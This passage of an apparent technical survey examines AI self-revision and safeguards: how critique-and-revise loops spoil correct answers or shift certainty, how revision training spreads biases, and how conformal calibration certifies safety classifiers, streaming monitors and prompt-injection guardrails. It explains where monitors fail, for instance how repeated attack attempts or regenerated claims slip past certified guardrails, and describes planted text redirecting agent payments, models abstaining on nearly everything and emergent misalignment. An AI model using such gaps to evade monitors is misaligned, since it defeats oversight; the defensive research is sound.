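| Repairing the fault but changing another claim | The draft left out the ambulance. The revision adds it, but also changes "won't open her airways" to "may not be enough". |
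| Leaving the fault in place | The draft wrongly recommended trying an antihistamine first. The revision adds a line about seeing a doctor and keeps the recommendation. |

The invented revision combines finding a fault that wasn't there with applying the wrong principle.

How much the choice of principle matters depends on the use. Bai and colleagues could draw principles at random because all 16 concerned harmlessness and many were similar. Using more of them didn't noticeably change the harmlessness scores. Bell and colleagues' example principles are more varied, and also tell the assistant to present different perspectives, ask for missing context and be concise. With the allergy question, asking for more context would waste time, while being concise would favour the original draft. Scoring the draft on every principle avoids choosing one, but the model must still prioritise among them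 when they conflict.

### Abandoning answers that were already right

Asking a model to check its work can make it abandon good answers. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Alignment Paradox* with short factual questions that models had answered with at least 95% confidence, using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. They asked each model to review its own answer and repeat it if certain. If the model found an error or any uncertainty, it was to correct the answer or reply "I do not know". This instruction works much like a principle against stating anything doubtful.

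| Model | Confident errors removed | Confident right answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 6.8% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.0% | 99.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.4% | 93.6% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 99.5% | 1.9% |

The last model replied "I do not know" to almost everything, including 407 questions that it had answered correctly. Its 99.5% is high only because the study counts an abstention as removing an error. The 1.9% is an outlier for self-correction, produced by one model's reaction to a prompt that let it abstain. But it shows that a review instruction that is nearly harmless with one model can be disastrous with another.

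Reviewing can do net damage even where the results look milder, because models are usually right when they are this confident. Across all 22,267 questions in the study, Llama-3.1-8B gave 4,996 confident right answers and 596 confident wrong ones. At the rates in the table, reviewing all of these answers would remove about 80 errors and spoil about 320 right answers. Reviewing would break even if about 32% of the confident answers were wrong, but only 11% were. With Mistral-7B, reviewing would help overall, removing about 93 errors and spoiling about 33 right answers.

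The first three models failed most often by leaving the fault in place. After the review, 87% to 94% of their confident errors remained. A user who knew that the model had checked its answer might trust it more, with little reason to.

A gate could leave answers unrevised when the model gives them consistently. *When to Vote, When to Rewrite* (Lin, Ji and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this, though its models rewrote mathematics problems instead of answers. Rewriting a problem and solving it again lowered accuracy when at least five of six sampled answers agreed, and raised it when fewer did. But a gate based on agreement would also leave consistent errors unrevised. When Huang and colleagues sampled further answers to questions that models had got wrong with high confidence, 68% of the errors kept recurring in identical form.

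### How certainty changes during a rewrite

The allergy revision weakened a firm statement, but ordinary rewriting often turns a tentative statement into a definite one. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, measured this on 1,200 clinical documents, including hospital notes and pathology reports. They marked 9,184 places where the text stated how certain something was, such as "possible pneumonia". They then had three models summarise each document for another clinician and rewrite it in plain language for the patient.

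With basic instructions, the models kept the original level of certainty less than half the time. They turned about two in five of the marked statements into definite assertions. Telling them to keep hedged statements hedged didn't fully prevent this. This matters because a possible diagnosis may call for another scan, while a definite one may lead straight to treatment.

A rule-based program found the marked statements, and reviewers judged 82% of a sample to be correct. Some of the apparent changes may therefore be labelling mistakes, but too few to explain the result. The models also weren't following a list of principles. The study measures what can happen to claims during any rewrite, including claims that a critique never mentions.

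*From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) reports that changes in certainty accumulated over successive rewrites of medical text, while in scientific text most of them happened in the first rewrite. In one case, the small model Qwen3-8B paraphrased a radiologist's tentative impression as a confident attribution, which could have led a clinician to treat the patient prematurely for chronic lung disease. A qualification would survive four rewrites about 66% of the time if each rewrite had a 90% chance of preserving it.

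A rewriter told to be more cautious may therefore weaken the statement that was criticised but strengthen others. In the allergy case, it could turn the instruction to use the pen into a suggestion, while changing "an antihistamine may ease the hives" to "an antihistamine relieves the symptoms". Someone who checked only whether the revision sounded more cautious could miss the second change.

### Why a fluent revision hides the guess

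Unlike a refusal, a revision gives the user a complete, well-written answer with no trace of the draft. The revision template in *Beyond Preferences* (2026), which is used to produce training data, instructs the model not to refer directly to the initial answer and to make only the changes that the critique calls for. The second instruction should reduce accidental changes, but the template also specifies a short answer, which could lead the model to cut qualifications.

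Comparing the revision with the draft would help, but a reader who has both can still miss a change. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, November 2026) tested whether a model judge would notice an altered claim more reliably when it was the only change or when it was part of a broader rewrite. Kaliutau made one change in each of 80 short passages, such as "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent", or "often" to "always". Another model then reworded the rest of each passage but kept the altered sentence word for word.

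Four judges saw the original passage beside each altered version and decided whether the meaning had survived. They should have rejected every version. In a third condition, the judges saw the same rewrites with a checklist that told them to look for changes in qualifications, frequency, scope, cause and certainty. They wrongly approved:

| Judge | Single change only | Same change inside a rewrite | Same rewrite, with checklist |
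|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |

On passages with a usable verdict in both conditions, placing a change inside a rewrite raised wrong approvals by 23.3 to 60.0 percentage points, and the checklist then lowered them by 24.0 to 76.0 points. No judge approved a change on its own and then rejected the same change inside a rewrite.

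Sometimes a judge noticed the change and approved it anyway. One passage began "We often mistake familiarity for understanding", and the altered version replaced "often" with "always". DeepSeek rejected this change when it was the only one. When the rest of the passage was rewritten too, DeepSeek approved it, calling the change a minor shift that didn't affect the overall meaning. It was less strict here, perhaps because a single word seems less important when everything around it is different too. With the checklist, it rejected the same rewrite.

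The design doesn't completely isolate the effect of fluent wording. In a review of 24 rewrites, 20 contained at least one further possible change in meaning. That makes approving them an even worse mistake, but it also means that the two settings in which judges saw each edit differed in more than fluency. Kaliutau also planted the errors, so the results don't estimate how often real rewriters make them. Some verdicts were missing, and only three of the eight comparisons met the coverage and control standards set in advance, although the missing verdicts couldn't have reversed any of the eight effects.

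It is also unclear how often the checklist would reject good revisions. The test's acceptable versions differed from the original only in their heading, which made them much easier to approve than full paraphrases. GLM accepted 69 of 77 of these with the checklist and 74 of 78 without it. If the checklist also rejected a large share of faithful rewrites, it would be much less useful than these figures suggest.

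These judges could see the original answer and had only one question to decide. An ordinary user doesn't see the original and has no reason to suspect that it was rewritten. Changing only the faulty sentence and showing the old wording beside the new would make the change easier to check. Local changes may also do less damage. In the *Logical AI OS* tests described earlier, patching parts of an answer left more answers usable than redoing them completely.

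### When revisions become training data

Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the revisions from all four rounds, and on ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful. Bell and colleagues likewise show that the drafts and revisions their system produces in use can serve as training data. Unlike classifiers trained from a constitution, which learn to score text, a model trained on revisions learns to write text like the revisions. It no longer needs a separate critique for each answer, but that leaves no unrevised draft to compare with the final text. Training on revisions can also affect how the model responds to questions whose answers were never revised.

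Training combines many revisions, so the direction of their errors matters as well as the number. If 10,000 revisions each push the model one unit towards or away from some habit at random, most of the pushes cancel, leaving a typical net push of about 100 units. If each revision pushes only a tenth of a unit but always in the same direction, the net push is 1,000 units.

#### A sunset in every picture

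In *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (November 2026), Li, Chen and colleagues trained text-to-image models using a critic that checks each picture and rewrites the prompt. If someone asked for four brown monkeys and got three, the critic would correct the number but might also put the monkeys on a mossy log at sunset. The standard critic added unrequested scenery or lighting in 59% to 74% of its revisions.

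The researchers then told the critic to put warm sunset light in every revised scene, without changing how it diagnosed errors. In one model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, sunsets appeared in 2.2% of pictures before training and more than 80% by the fifth round. When the researchers updated the teaching model from the student after every round, sunsets appeared in 98% of pictures within two rounds under one method. Each new teacher already had the bias, and training the student on it made the bias stronger. Instructing the critic to restrain its rewriting didn't solve the problem.

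Unrelated errors did far less damage. The researchers replaced some of the valid critiques with critiques of other failed pictures. With their own training method, the score for matching the prompt fell from 30.9 to 30.4 when a quarter were replaced, and to 28.4 when half were. The score before any training was 19.6, so the model kept more than three-quarters of the improvement even with half the critiques irrelevant.

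Their method separates the correction from the rest of the rewrite. The critic's description has a slot for the faulty detail, which the system fills once with "four" and once with "three". It then trains on the difference between the model's responses to the two descriptions. The monkeys, log and sunset appear in both descriptions, so their effects largely cancel. With this method, the share of sunsets stayed close to its original level.

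#### How far this applies to text

The build-up of habits probably carries over to text. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce every word of a revised answer, including those that had nothing to do with the fault. There is also evidence that errors in rewritten text lean in one direction. Du and colleagues describe the main failure in their clinical tests as a systematic bias towards definite statements, not random noise. Similarly, if a critic tends to exaggerate harm, training on its revisions could teach a model to add warnings to everything.

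Bai and colleagues similarly found that models they trained for too long became too harsh or added stock reassurances, such as telling the user "you are valid, valued, and cared for". This happened in the later stage of their method, in which a model learns from comparisons between pairs of answers, so it is only indirect evidence about training on revisions. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

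Unrelated errors may be less likely to cancel in text than in the image experiments. The image researchers assigned the wrong critiques at random, and their method also kept pulling the model back towards its response to the user's original prompt, which plain fine-tuning on revised answers does not do. And if the only revision in the training data that mentions a rare drug gives the wrong dose, no other revision can cancel the mistake.

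Li and colleagues point out that some training methods for language models cancel differences in style by putting good and bad answers in a shared template. Fine-tuning on whole revisions, as in Bai and colleagues' method and *Beyond Preferences*, doesn't do this.

#### Correcting bad medical advice

Training on revisions can also work very well. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, compared two remedies for a training set that was half bad medical advice and half ordinary chat. One was to delete some of the bad answers, and the other was to have a model rewrite them to be accurate and safe while still answering the question.

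A judge model scored the advice for badness on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 81.0 for the original advice and 1.7 for the rewritten advice, though 14 of the 1,712 rewrites still scored above 50.

Epifano then trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on each version of the data and put 56 open questions to it. With the data untouched, 28.5% of its coherent answers were misaligned. After the changes, the rates were:

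| Share of bad answers changed | After deleting them | After correcting them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Correction also worked better than deletion at the 25% level with a second model and with financial advice. Each result is an average of only three training runs, and the difference at 10% could be chance. New wording alone didn't seem to explain the improvement. When Epifano had the bad answers paraphrased with their bad advice intact, the rate was 29.6%. The paraphrasing sometimes changed the meaning, though. For example, "often considered harmless" became "completely safe".

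A short round of training on the corrections also repaired a model that had already learned from the bad data, cutting its rate of misaligned answers from 28.5% to 2.4%. The same amount of training on ordinary chat cut the rate to 14.9%. Training on correct answers to other medical questions cut it to 2.5%, so much of the benefit came from good medical advice in general. The repaired model's medical answers were still somewhat worse than the original model's, and Epifano didn't test whether the repair would survive further training.

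The rewriter's task was easy because Epifano knew which answers were bad and sent it only those. A rewriter that had to find the bad answers itself would also revise some good ones, as happened in the self-correction tests. The bad answers might have been easy to find in this case, though, since a judge model separated the bad advice from the ordinary chat almost perfectly. An explicit instruction to answer as a careful, harm-avoiding assistant added no measurable benefit in a test on unrelated topics.

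Common benchmarks would not have shown most of these differences. Epifano's trained models all scored within one point of the original model on combined sets of multiple-choice medical questions, but the judged quality of their written advice varied by more than 50 points. Unchanged scores on GSM8K and MMLU are therefore weak evidence that a rewriter like *Reflect* preserves the quality of its answers.

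## Statistical limits on how often a safeguard intervenes wrongly

Developers often set a classifier's threshold by counting false positives on a sample of traffic. But a threshold that flags 1% of the sample may flag more than 1% of new requests, because samples vary by chance. Conformal calibration accounts for this variation by setting the threshold so that, averaged over possible samples, new benign requests trigger the safeguard no more often than a chosen limit. It works with any score, even one that is poor at separating harmful requests from benign ones.

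### The 990th score

The method has four steps:

1. Collect *n* benign requests that played no part in training the classifier.
2. Score them and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose a limit *α* on false positives and compute *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Intervene only when a new request scores above the *k*-th smallest score.

With 999 benign requests and a limit of 1%, *k* is 1,000 × 0.99, so the threshold is the 990th score.

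This works because if a new benign request comes from the same source as the 999, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 in the combined set. It scores above the 990th calibration score only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a probability of at most 10/1,000, or 1%, since ties can only lower the chance. The argument uses only ranks, so the score can be a badly calibrated probability, a cosine similarity or any other number.

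The extra 1 in the formula matters most when the sample is small. With 100 benign requests and a 1% limit, the formula sets the threshold at the 100th score, the highest in the sample. The 99th score would be too low, even though exactly one request in the sample scores above it. A new request would exceed that score if it ranked 100th or 101st among all 101 requests, which happens about 2% of the time.

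A stricter limit needs more examples. For a limit of 0.1%, 999 benign requests are just enough, and the threshold is the highest score among them. With 998, the formula sets the threshold at the 999th score, but there are only 998 scores, so only a safeguard that never intervenes meets the limit. In general, the lowest achievable limit with *n* benign requests is 1/(*n* + 1).

A safeguard that scores a reply after every token has many chances to raise a false alarm. If its false alarm rate were limited to 1% per token, far more than 1% of long safe replies would trigger an alarm. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, therefore count a false alarm if the monitor fires at any point in a safe reply. To limit the rate of false alarms per reply, a developer has to calibrate on the most alarming score in each safe reply.

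All this assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration cases together with the new case would leave the probabilities unchanged. The assumption fails if the developer calibrates on requests used to train the classifier, because those will probably get unusually low scores and make the threshold too low. But it is less restrictive than it sounds. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) gives the example of a company that picks attackers at random from a pool and asks each to hold one conversation with a model. The conversations are exchangeable even though the messages within them aren't, because an attacker can adapt from one message to the next.

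### Unlucky calibration sets

The 1% limit is an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have collected, but a developer normally has only one. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes a company that buys one expensive data set and uses it to screen all later data. If the set happens to contain few high-scoring benign cases, the threshold will be too low for every later request.

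When the scores have no ties, the true false-positive rate varies across calibration sets exactly according to a beta distribution, Beta(*ℓ*, *n* + 1 − *ℓ*), where *ℓ* is (*n* + 1)*α* rounded down. For 999 examples and a 1% limit, this is Beta(10, 990), which has a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. About 46% of calibration sets would produce a true rate above 1%, and about 7% would produce one above 1.5%.

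A developer who wants assurance about their particular calibration set can use a stronger guarantee, under which all but a small share *δ* of calibration sets give a true false-positive rate within the limit. This requires a higher threshold. With 999 examples, a 1% limit and 90% confidence, the threshold rises from the 990th score to the 994th, and the average false-positive rate falls to 0.6%. The safeguard then misses more harm than it would if the developer knew the true rate. The stronger guarantee also needs more data. Meeting a 0.1% limit with 90% confidence takes 2,302 examples, compared with 999 to meet it on average.

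Schirmer and colleagues compared the two kinds of guarantee on monitors that watched for wrong mathematical solutions and harmful replies. Monitors with either guarantee kept false alarms within their limits, but those with the stronger guarantee caught fewer of the wrong mathematical solutions. Detection also depended heavily on the quality of the monitor's score. With false alarms at about 30%, a monitor that used scores from a model trained to check mathematical reasoning caught over 90% of Mistral-7B's wrong solutions, while one that used Mistral-7B's confidence in its own words caught about half.

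### ConformalGuard

Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, applied the method to email filtering, where a false positive is a legitimate email that gets flagged. They used three models to score each email for suspiciousness. They fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, for the task, and prompted Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o for a probability. Aiming for a false-positive rate of at most 1%, they compared a threshold chosen on an ordinary validation set with a conformal threshold from 2,000 separate legitimate emails.

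| Model | Distinct scores | False positives, ordinary → conformal | Harmful emails caught, ordinary → conformal |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% → 0.6% | 99.6% → 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% → 0.8% | 93.8% → 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% → 0.1% | 88.7% → 56.4% |

Whether Claude's result is an improvement depends on how common harmful email is. In 10,000 emails of which 200 are harmful, the conformal threshold would flag about 314 fewer legitimate emails and miss about 13 more harmful ones. That is an improvement unless missing a harmful email is more than about 25 times as bad as flagging a legitimate one. If half the emails were harmful, the threshold would do more harm than good even if the two errors were equally serious.

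#### Why recalibrating the scores changed nothing

Bista and colleagues also tried two standard ways of correcting badly calibrated scores, temperature scaling and isotonic regression. Isotonic regression replaces the scores with estimated probabilities while never reversing their order. With Claude and GPT-4o, scores corrected by either method flagged exactly as many emails as the uncorrected scores did.

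This happened because Claude's scores were coarse, with only 11 values, such as 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8. Recalibration might turn every 0.7 into 0.6 and every 0.8 into 0.75, but emails that shared a score still share one, and the groups stay in the same order. The threshold then falls between the same two groups, and the system flags the same emails.

Conformal calibration can't split a group either. It can only choose a different gap between groups, by counting the legitimate emails above each one. GPT-4o did poorly because two adjacent gaps had false-positive rates of 1.5% and 0.1%. A 1% limit ruled out the first, and the second missed nearly half the harmful emails. Bista and colleagues say they would reject that scorer.

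Finer scores helped. Averaging GPT-4o's scores over three runs with some randomness produced 105 distinct scores and caught 73.2% of harmful emails with 0.5% false positives, at three times the cost. Breaking ties at random caught 80.0%, but 17.2% of decisions depended on the random draw, so the filter could block an email once and pass an identical one the next time.

The comparison probably overstates the conformal method's advantage in Claude's case. The validation set contained 1,705 legitimate emails. A threshold with a true false-positive rate of 4% would flag about 68 of them, when the target allowed only 17, so chance is unlikely to explain the overshoot. Tied scores are a more likely cause. If many emails share the score at the 99th percentile, a system that flags everything at or above that score will flag all of them. A developer who checked for ties might have found the better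 threshold without conformal theory. Bista and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary threshold can match theirs exactly if someone knows where to set it.

They also set different limits for different responses. At most 10% of legitimate emails should reach an analyst, at most 1% a specialist, and at most 0.5% should be blocked automatically. This suits safeguards with several possible responses, because a developer can set the strictest limit on the response that does the most damage when it is wrong.

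### Limiting missed attacks instead

A developer can instead calibrate on attacks. Zhang and colleagues collect conversations in which a user leads a model towards a harmful answer over several messages, and mark where each one first becomes unsafe. They then set the threshold so that the system stops at least a chosen share of new attacks in time. A system that refuses to start any conversation also meets this guarantee, just as a system that never intervenes meets any limit on false positives.

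One threshold may not be able to satisfy limits on both false positives and missed attacks. The benign examples set its minimum, and the attacks set its maximum. If the minimum is above the maximum, the developer has to relax a limit or find a better score. For example, at the threshold that kept false positives below 1%, Claude's email scores missed 12.5% of harmful emails, so they couldn't also have met a 10% limit on misses.

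#### Certifying a prompt

Many guardrails are general-purpose language models prompted to answer BLOCK or ALLOW. They produce no score, so a developer has no threshold to adjust but can change the prompt. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, search for a prompt that lets through as many benign inputs as possible while keeping missed attacks below a limit with 90% confidence.

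The simpler method, CPS, writes 20 prompts using training data and tests each on attacks it has kept aside. For each prompt, it computes an upper bound on the true rate of missed attacks using the Clopper–Pearson formula, a standard way to bound a rate from a count. Any of the 20 tests could make a prompt look better than it is by luck, so CPS divides the permitted 10% chance of error equally, allowing 0.5% per prompt. It keeps the prompts whose bound is within the limit and picks the one that lets through the largest number of benign inputs.

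With a smaller test set, a prompt needs a lower miss rate to meet the same limit. BIPIA, a collection of documents, some of which contain hidden instructions, supplied 903 attacks for this step. To meet a 10% limit, a prompt could miss at most 67 of them (7.4%). Deepset, a smaller collection of direct attacks, supplied 149, of which a prompt could miss at most 5 (3.4%).

In 4 of 12 settings, CPS found no prompt it could certify. The second method, CRISP, keeps rewriting prompts in response to the results, and it succeeded in all 12. But a prompt adjusted repeatedly to pass the same test may be overfitted to it. CRISP therefore limits how much information about the reserved attacks reaches the search, by rounding some results before releasing them and stopping when the search has used up its allowance.

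With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, CRISP's prompts gave these results on new data:

| Limit on missed attacks | BIPIA: attacks missed | BIPIA: benign inputs passed | Deepset: attacks missed | Deepset: benign inputs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 78% | 4% | 94% |
| 20% | 14% | 85% | 5% | 99% |
| 30% | 18% | 89% | 9% | 100% |

The original prompt blocked 7% of benign BIPIA documents but missed 38% of the attacks. Meeting the 10% limit raised the share of benign documents blocked to 22%. That share also depends on how well the search for a prompt works. With the older GPT-4o-mini as the judge and the same 10% limit, CPS found a prompt that blocked 16% of benign documents, while CRISP's blocked 42%.

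Jawad and colleagues repeated the CRISP experiment on 50 random splits of BIPIA. Every prompt that CRISP certified stayed within its limit, but the miss rate averaged only 9% under a 20% limit and 15% under a 30% limit. A less cautious prompt could therefore have passed more benign documents and still met the limit.

### Certifying what a model writes

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) goes further and intervenes in the reply itself. A guardrail model checks the text after each claim, usually a sentence. If the guardrail's confidence that the text is safe is too low, the system deletes the latest claim and generates another. If it gets stuck, it disturbs the language model's stored computations to produce something different.

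Certifying a configuration involves running it on a set of calibration prompts, averaging the guardrail's risk scores for the replies, and computing an upper bound on the average risk score for new prompts. For example, if 500 replies had an average risk score of 5%, the bound at 90% confidence would be about 7%. In tests on harmful requests with added text designed to defeat a model's safety training, measured risk stayed below the 10% limit in every certified configuration.

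The certified risk is the risk as measured by the guardrail, so a harmful reply that the guardrail rates as safe adds almost nothing to it. Regenerating rejected claims makes this worse, because each attempt is another chance for the guardrail to accept a harmful claim. Suppose the guardrail wrongly accepts 5% of harmful claims, its errors are independent, and the model keeps producing harmful claims. There is then a 64% chance that it accepts one within 20 attempts, and the certified risk would still be very low.

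Kang and colleagues also argue that the basic version of their method, without the disturbances, produces the same mixture of replies as the original model would after removing every reply the guardrail rejects. This is true if the method regenerates whole replies, but not always if it regenerates one claim at a time. Suppose a model begins half its replies with sentence A and half with sentence B, and the guardrail accepts both. It then accepts every continuation of A but only a tenth of the continuations of B. After removing rejected replies, about 91% of those left would begin with A. Retrying only the second sentence keeps that share at 50%, so many more of the final replies begin with B, even though the guardrail rejects most of its continuations.

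The experiments measured risk and running time but not the quality of answers to benign requests, so the guardrail's effect on usefulness is unknown. If it wrongly rejects a correct sentence, the system replaces that sentence, and the user sees no sign of the change. The system took about seven seconds per reply, or under five when it reused earlier computations, compared with more than 40 for generating ten replies and choosing the safest.

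### When the only certified choice is to abstain

Sometimes no threshold can meet a limit without leaving many cases undecided. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates how many. Suppose a system's outputs are wrong with probability *μ*, and its developers want at most a share *α* of the outputs they use to be wrong. If *μ* is higher than *α*, they have to withhold at least this share:

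minimum abstention = (*μ* − *α*)/(1 − *α*)

Even the best possible method, which withholds only wrong outputs, must withhold enough of them to bring the error rate of the rest down to *α*. In Kotte's tests, a 72-billion-parameter model had an error rate of 24% when picking out names in news stories. For a 10% limit, the formula gives a minimum withholding rate of 15.6%. Out of 1,000 outputs, 240 are wrong, and withholding 156 of those leaves 84 wrong among 844, which is just under 10%.

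The same floor applies to a safeguard that guesses a target and enforces it. If 25% of its targets are wrong and its developers want at most 10% of the enforced ones to be wrong, it must leave at least 16.7% of cases alone. Leaving 16.7% alone is enough only if its confidence score ranks every wrong target below every right one. If the score contains no information about which targets are wrong, 25% of the enforced targets will be wrong however many cases the safeguard leaves alone, so it can meet the limit only by enforcing nothing.

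Real scores are far from perfect. Kotte tried to certify 716 combinations of model, task, score and error limit, with limits of 20% or lower, and the best of three statistical methods certified only 80. Most of the failures were on tasks where the error rate was well above the limit. On one set of factual questions, models were wrong 80% of the time on average, so meeting a 10% limit would have required withholding at least 78% of answers.

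Adjusting the threshold during use doesn't remove the floor. Kotte calibrated systems on one data set and ran them on another, where error rates were 40% to 84%. Both fixed thresholds and thresholds that adapted to observed errors exceeded the 10% limit in 14 of 16 cases. In the few cases that met the limit, nearly all outputs were withheld. A more cautious monitor met the limit in all 16 cases by withholding any output it couldn't certify, but it had to be given the right answer for every output, including those it withheld. A deployed safeguard rarely gets that information, since blocking a request doesn't reveal what the user would have done with the answer.

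### What the limits don't cover

The people who label the examples decide what a statistical limit counts as a mistake. If reviewers wrongly label the question about killing a Python process as harmful, it never enters the benign calibration set, and blocking it doesn't count as a false positive. Labelling harmful requests as benign can make a safeguard nearly useless. Suppose that 10 of the 999 "benign" requests are really harmful and have the ten highest scores. The 990th score, which sets the threshold, then belongs to a harmful request and is higher than the score of every truly benign request in the set. The safeguard will flag almost no benign requests, but it may also miss most attacks.

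The way a developer finds benign examples can also bias the sample. If the examples come only from emails that an earlier filter let through, they leave out the legitimate emails that look most suspicious, and the new threshold will be too low.

A limit on false positives can also fail when traffic changes. If 5% of benign requests are of a kind that the calibration set doesn't contain, a safeguard with a 1% limit can have a false-positive rate of almost 6%, because it might flag all of the new ones. CAST's failure on mathematics questions was an extreme case of applying a threshold to unfamiliar text. The effect was smaller in the email tests. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on Enron messages and tested it on legitimate email from another collection, its false-positive rate was 2.1%, about twice the limit. Claude stayed within the limit both in this test and when the collections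 were swapped.

Attackers mostly threaten the limits on missed attacks. Disguising a harmful request doesn't affect how often the system flags harmless ones, unless the attacker also gets examples into the calibration set. But a 10% limit on missed attacks applies only to single attempts at attacks like those in the test. Someone who tries 20 times, with an independent 10% chance each time, has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Jawad and colleagues allowed an attacker up to 100 variants of each attack, and CRISP's strictest prompt still missed no more than 7%. This result is encouraging, but the test used only 30 attacks, and the certificate doesn't cover repeated attempts.

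#### Small groups

As with the chemistry questions earlier, the average error rate can be low even when the rate in a small group is high. If the overall rate is limited to *α*, the rate in a group that makes up a share *p* of the cases can be as high as *α*/*p*. A 1% limit would therefore allow a safeguard to block every request from a group that makes up 1% of benign traffic.

Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, studied this problem in AI agents that send emails and make payments. An attacker may plant text that changes the recipient of a payment, which is much more serious than changing the wording of an email. Fields such as recipients made up about 12% of the total, so a 1% limit on missed attacks across all fields would still allow misses in about 8% of these fields. In one test with a 10% overall limit, violations got through in only 2.9% of all fields,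 but the system stopped none of the attacks on the crucial ones.

The remedy is to calibrate each group separately, but then every group needs enough examples. A 1% limit on false positives for advanced chemistry would require at least 99 benign chemistry requests. Rahman and colleagues had 145 to 531 examples of recipient-type fields for each model, which was enough for a 1% limit. For passwords and other credentials they had at most 22, and the lowest limit they could certify averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model. They had to pool those fields with others, which brings back some of the original problem. Using smaller and smaller groups can't fully solve it either. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that no method can guarantee a useful limit for every individual type of case without assumptions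 about the data.

#### How many flags are right

Limiting the false-positive rate doesn't limit the share of flags that are wrong. That share can be large when harm is rare, as in the earlier example of a million requests. Even with BERT's accurate scores and a false-positive rate of 0.6%, about 22% of flags would be wrong if 2% of emails were harmful.

Bates and colleagues use a different procedure, which can limit the share of flags that are wrong. They convert each new case's score into a conformal p-value by adding the case to the calibration set and computing the share of cases in that set that score at least as high. They then apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to a whole batch of cases. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies *p*<sub>(*j*)</sub> ≤ *jq*/*m*, and flags the first *j* cases. Assuming exchangeability, at most a share *q*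 of the flags will be wrong on average.

This procedure needs much more benign data when harm is rare. Flagging about 1,000 requests in a million with at most 10% of the flags wrong requires each flagged request to have a p-value no higher than 1,000 × 0.1/1,000,000, or 0.01%. The smallest possible p-value with *n* benign examples is 1/(*n* + 1), so the developer needs at least 9,999 examples. The procedure also requires the whole batch before it can flag anything, so it suits choosing past conversations for human review better than blocking replies as a model writes them.

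## Auditing a safeguard's interventions

When a safeguard makes a model's answers worse, its developers need to know whether it chose the wrong targets or failed to enforce the right ones, because the two faults need different repairs. An audit can separate them by running the same inputs with the safeguard off, with it on, and with it on while the auditors supply the true target.

Comparing the first two conditions gives the safeguard's actual effect, and comparing the first and third gives the effect it would have if it never guessed wrongly. If giving the safeguard the right answer barely improves the results, better guessing won't help much either, and the developers should work on enforcement.

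Some published results for GPT-4 come close to this design. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) tested models reviewing their own answers, with and without using the correct answers to decide when to stop. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) reanalysed the figures for 200 GSM8K problems. GPT-4 got 191 right without review, 183 after a round of review, and 195 when the correct answers were used to stop it from revising answers it already had right. The 12-answer difference between the two kinds of review is roughly the effect of not knowing which answers needed review.

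That experiment supplied only part of the target, because the model was told that an answer was wrong but not what the right one was. If a safeguard guesses both whether to intervene and what to aim for, auditors can replace the guesses with the correct answers one at a time. *When and How Much to Imagine* (2026) does this for a system that answers questions about a scene and can ask a second model to imagine it from other viewpoints. The system scored 77.3% by itself, 88.0% when experimenters used the ground truth to decide when it should call the second model, and 95.3% when they also picked the best of the imagined sequences. The gains of 10.7 and 7.3 points depend on the order of the two steps, so they aren't a unique measure of how much each kind of wrong guess lowered the score.

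A detector's accuracy can't replace the third condition. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) describes neurons whose activity helped detect hallucinations in medical answers. Steering those neurons more strongly didn't reliably change whether the answers were correct.

Auditors should also run the "off" condition twice, since models change some answers by chance. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) found that asking any of the five tested models to revise its answers to multiple-choice mathematics questions was no better than asking the questions again. When an oracle revealed which answers were wrong, some models corrected more of them than a random reshuffle would have, and others fewer. In another of Reitich's experiments, a model revised 357 programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them with no extra material and 100 when it also received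 material written by another model. Without the first figure, an auditor would have attributed all 100 failures to the extra material.

### Counting flips in both directions

GPT-4 had eight fewer correct answers after review, but the totals don't show how many answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Only nine were wrong before review, so Reitich concludes that review corrected between zero and nine answers and spoiled between eight and 17.

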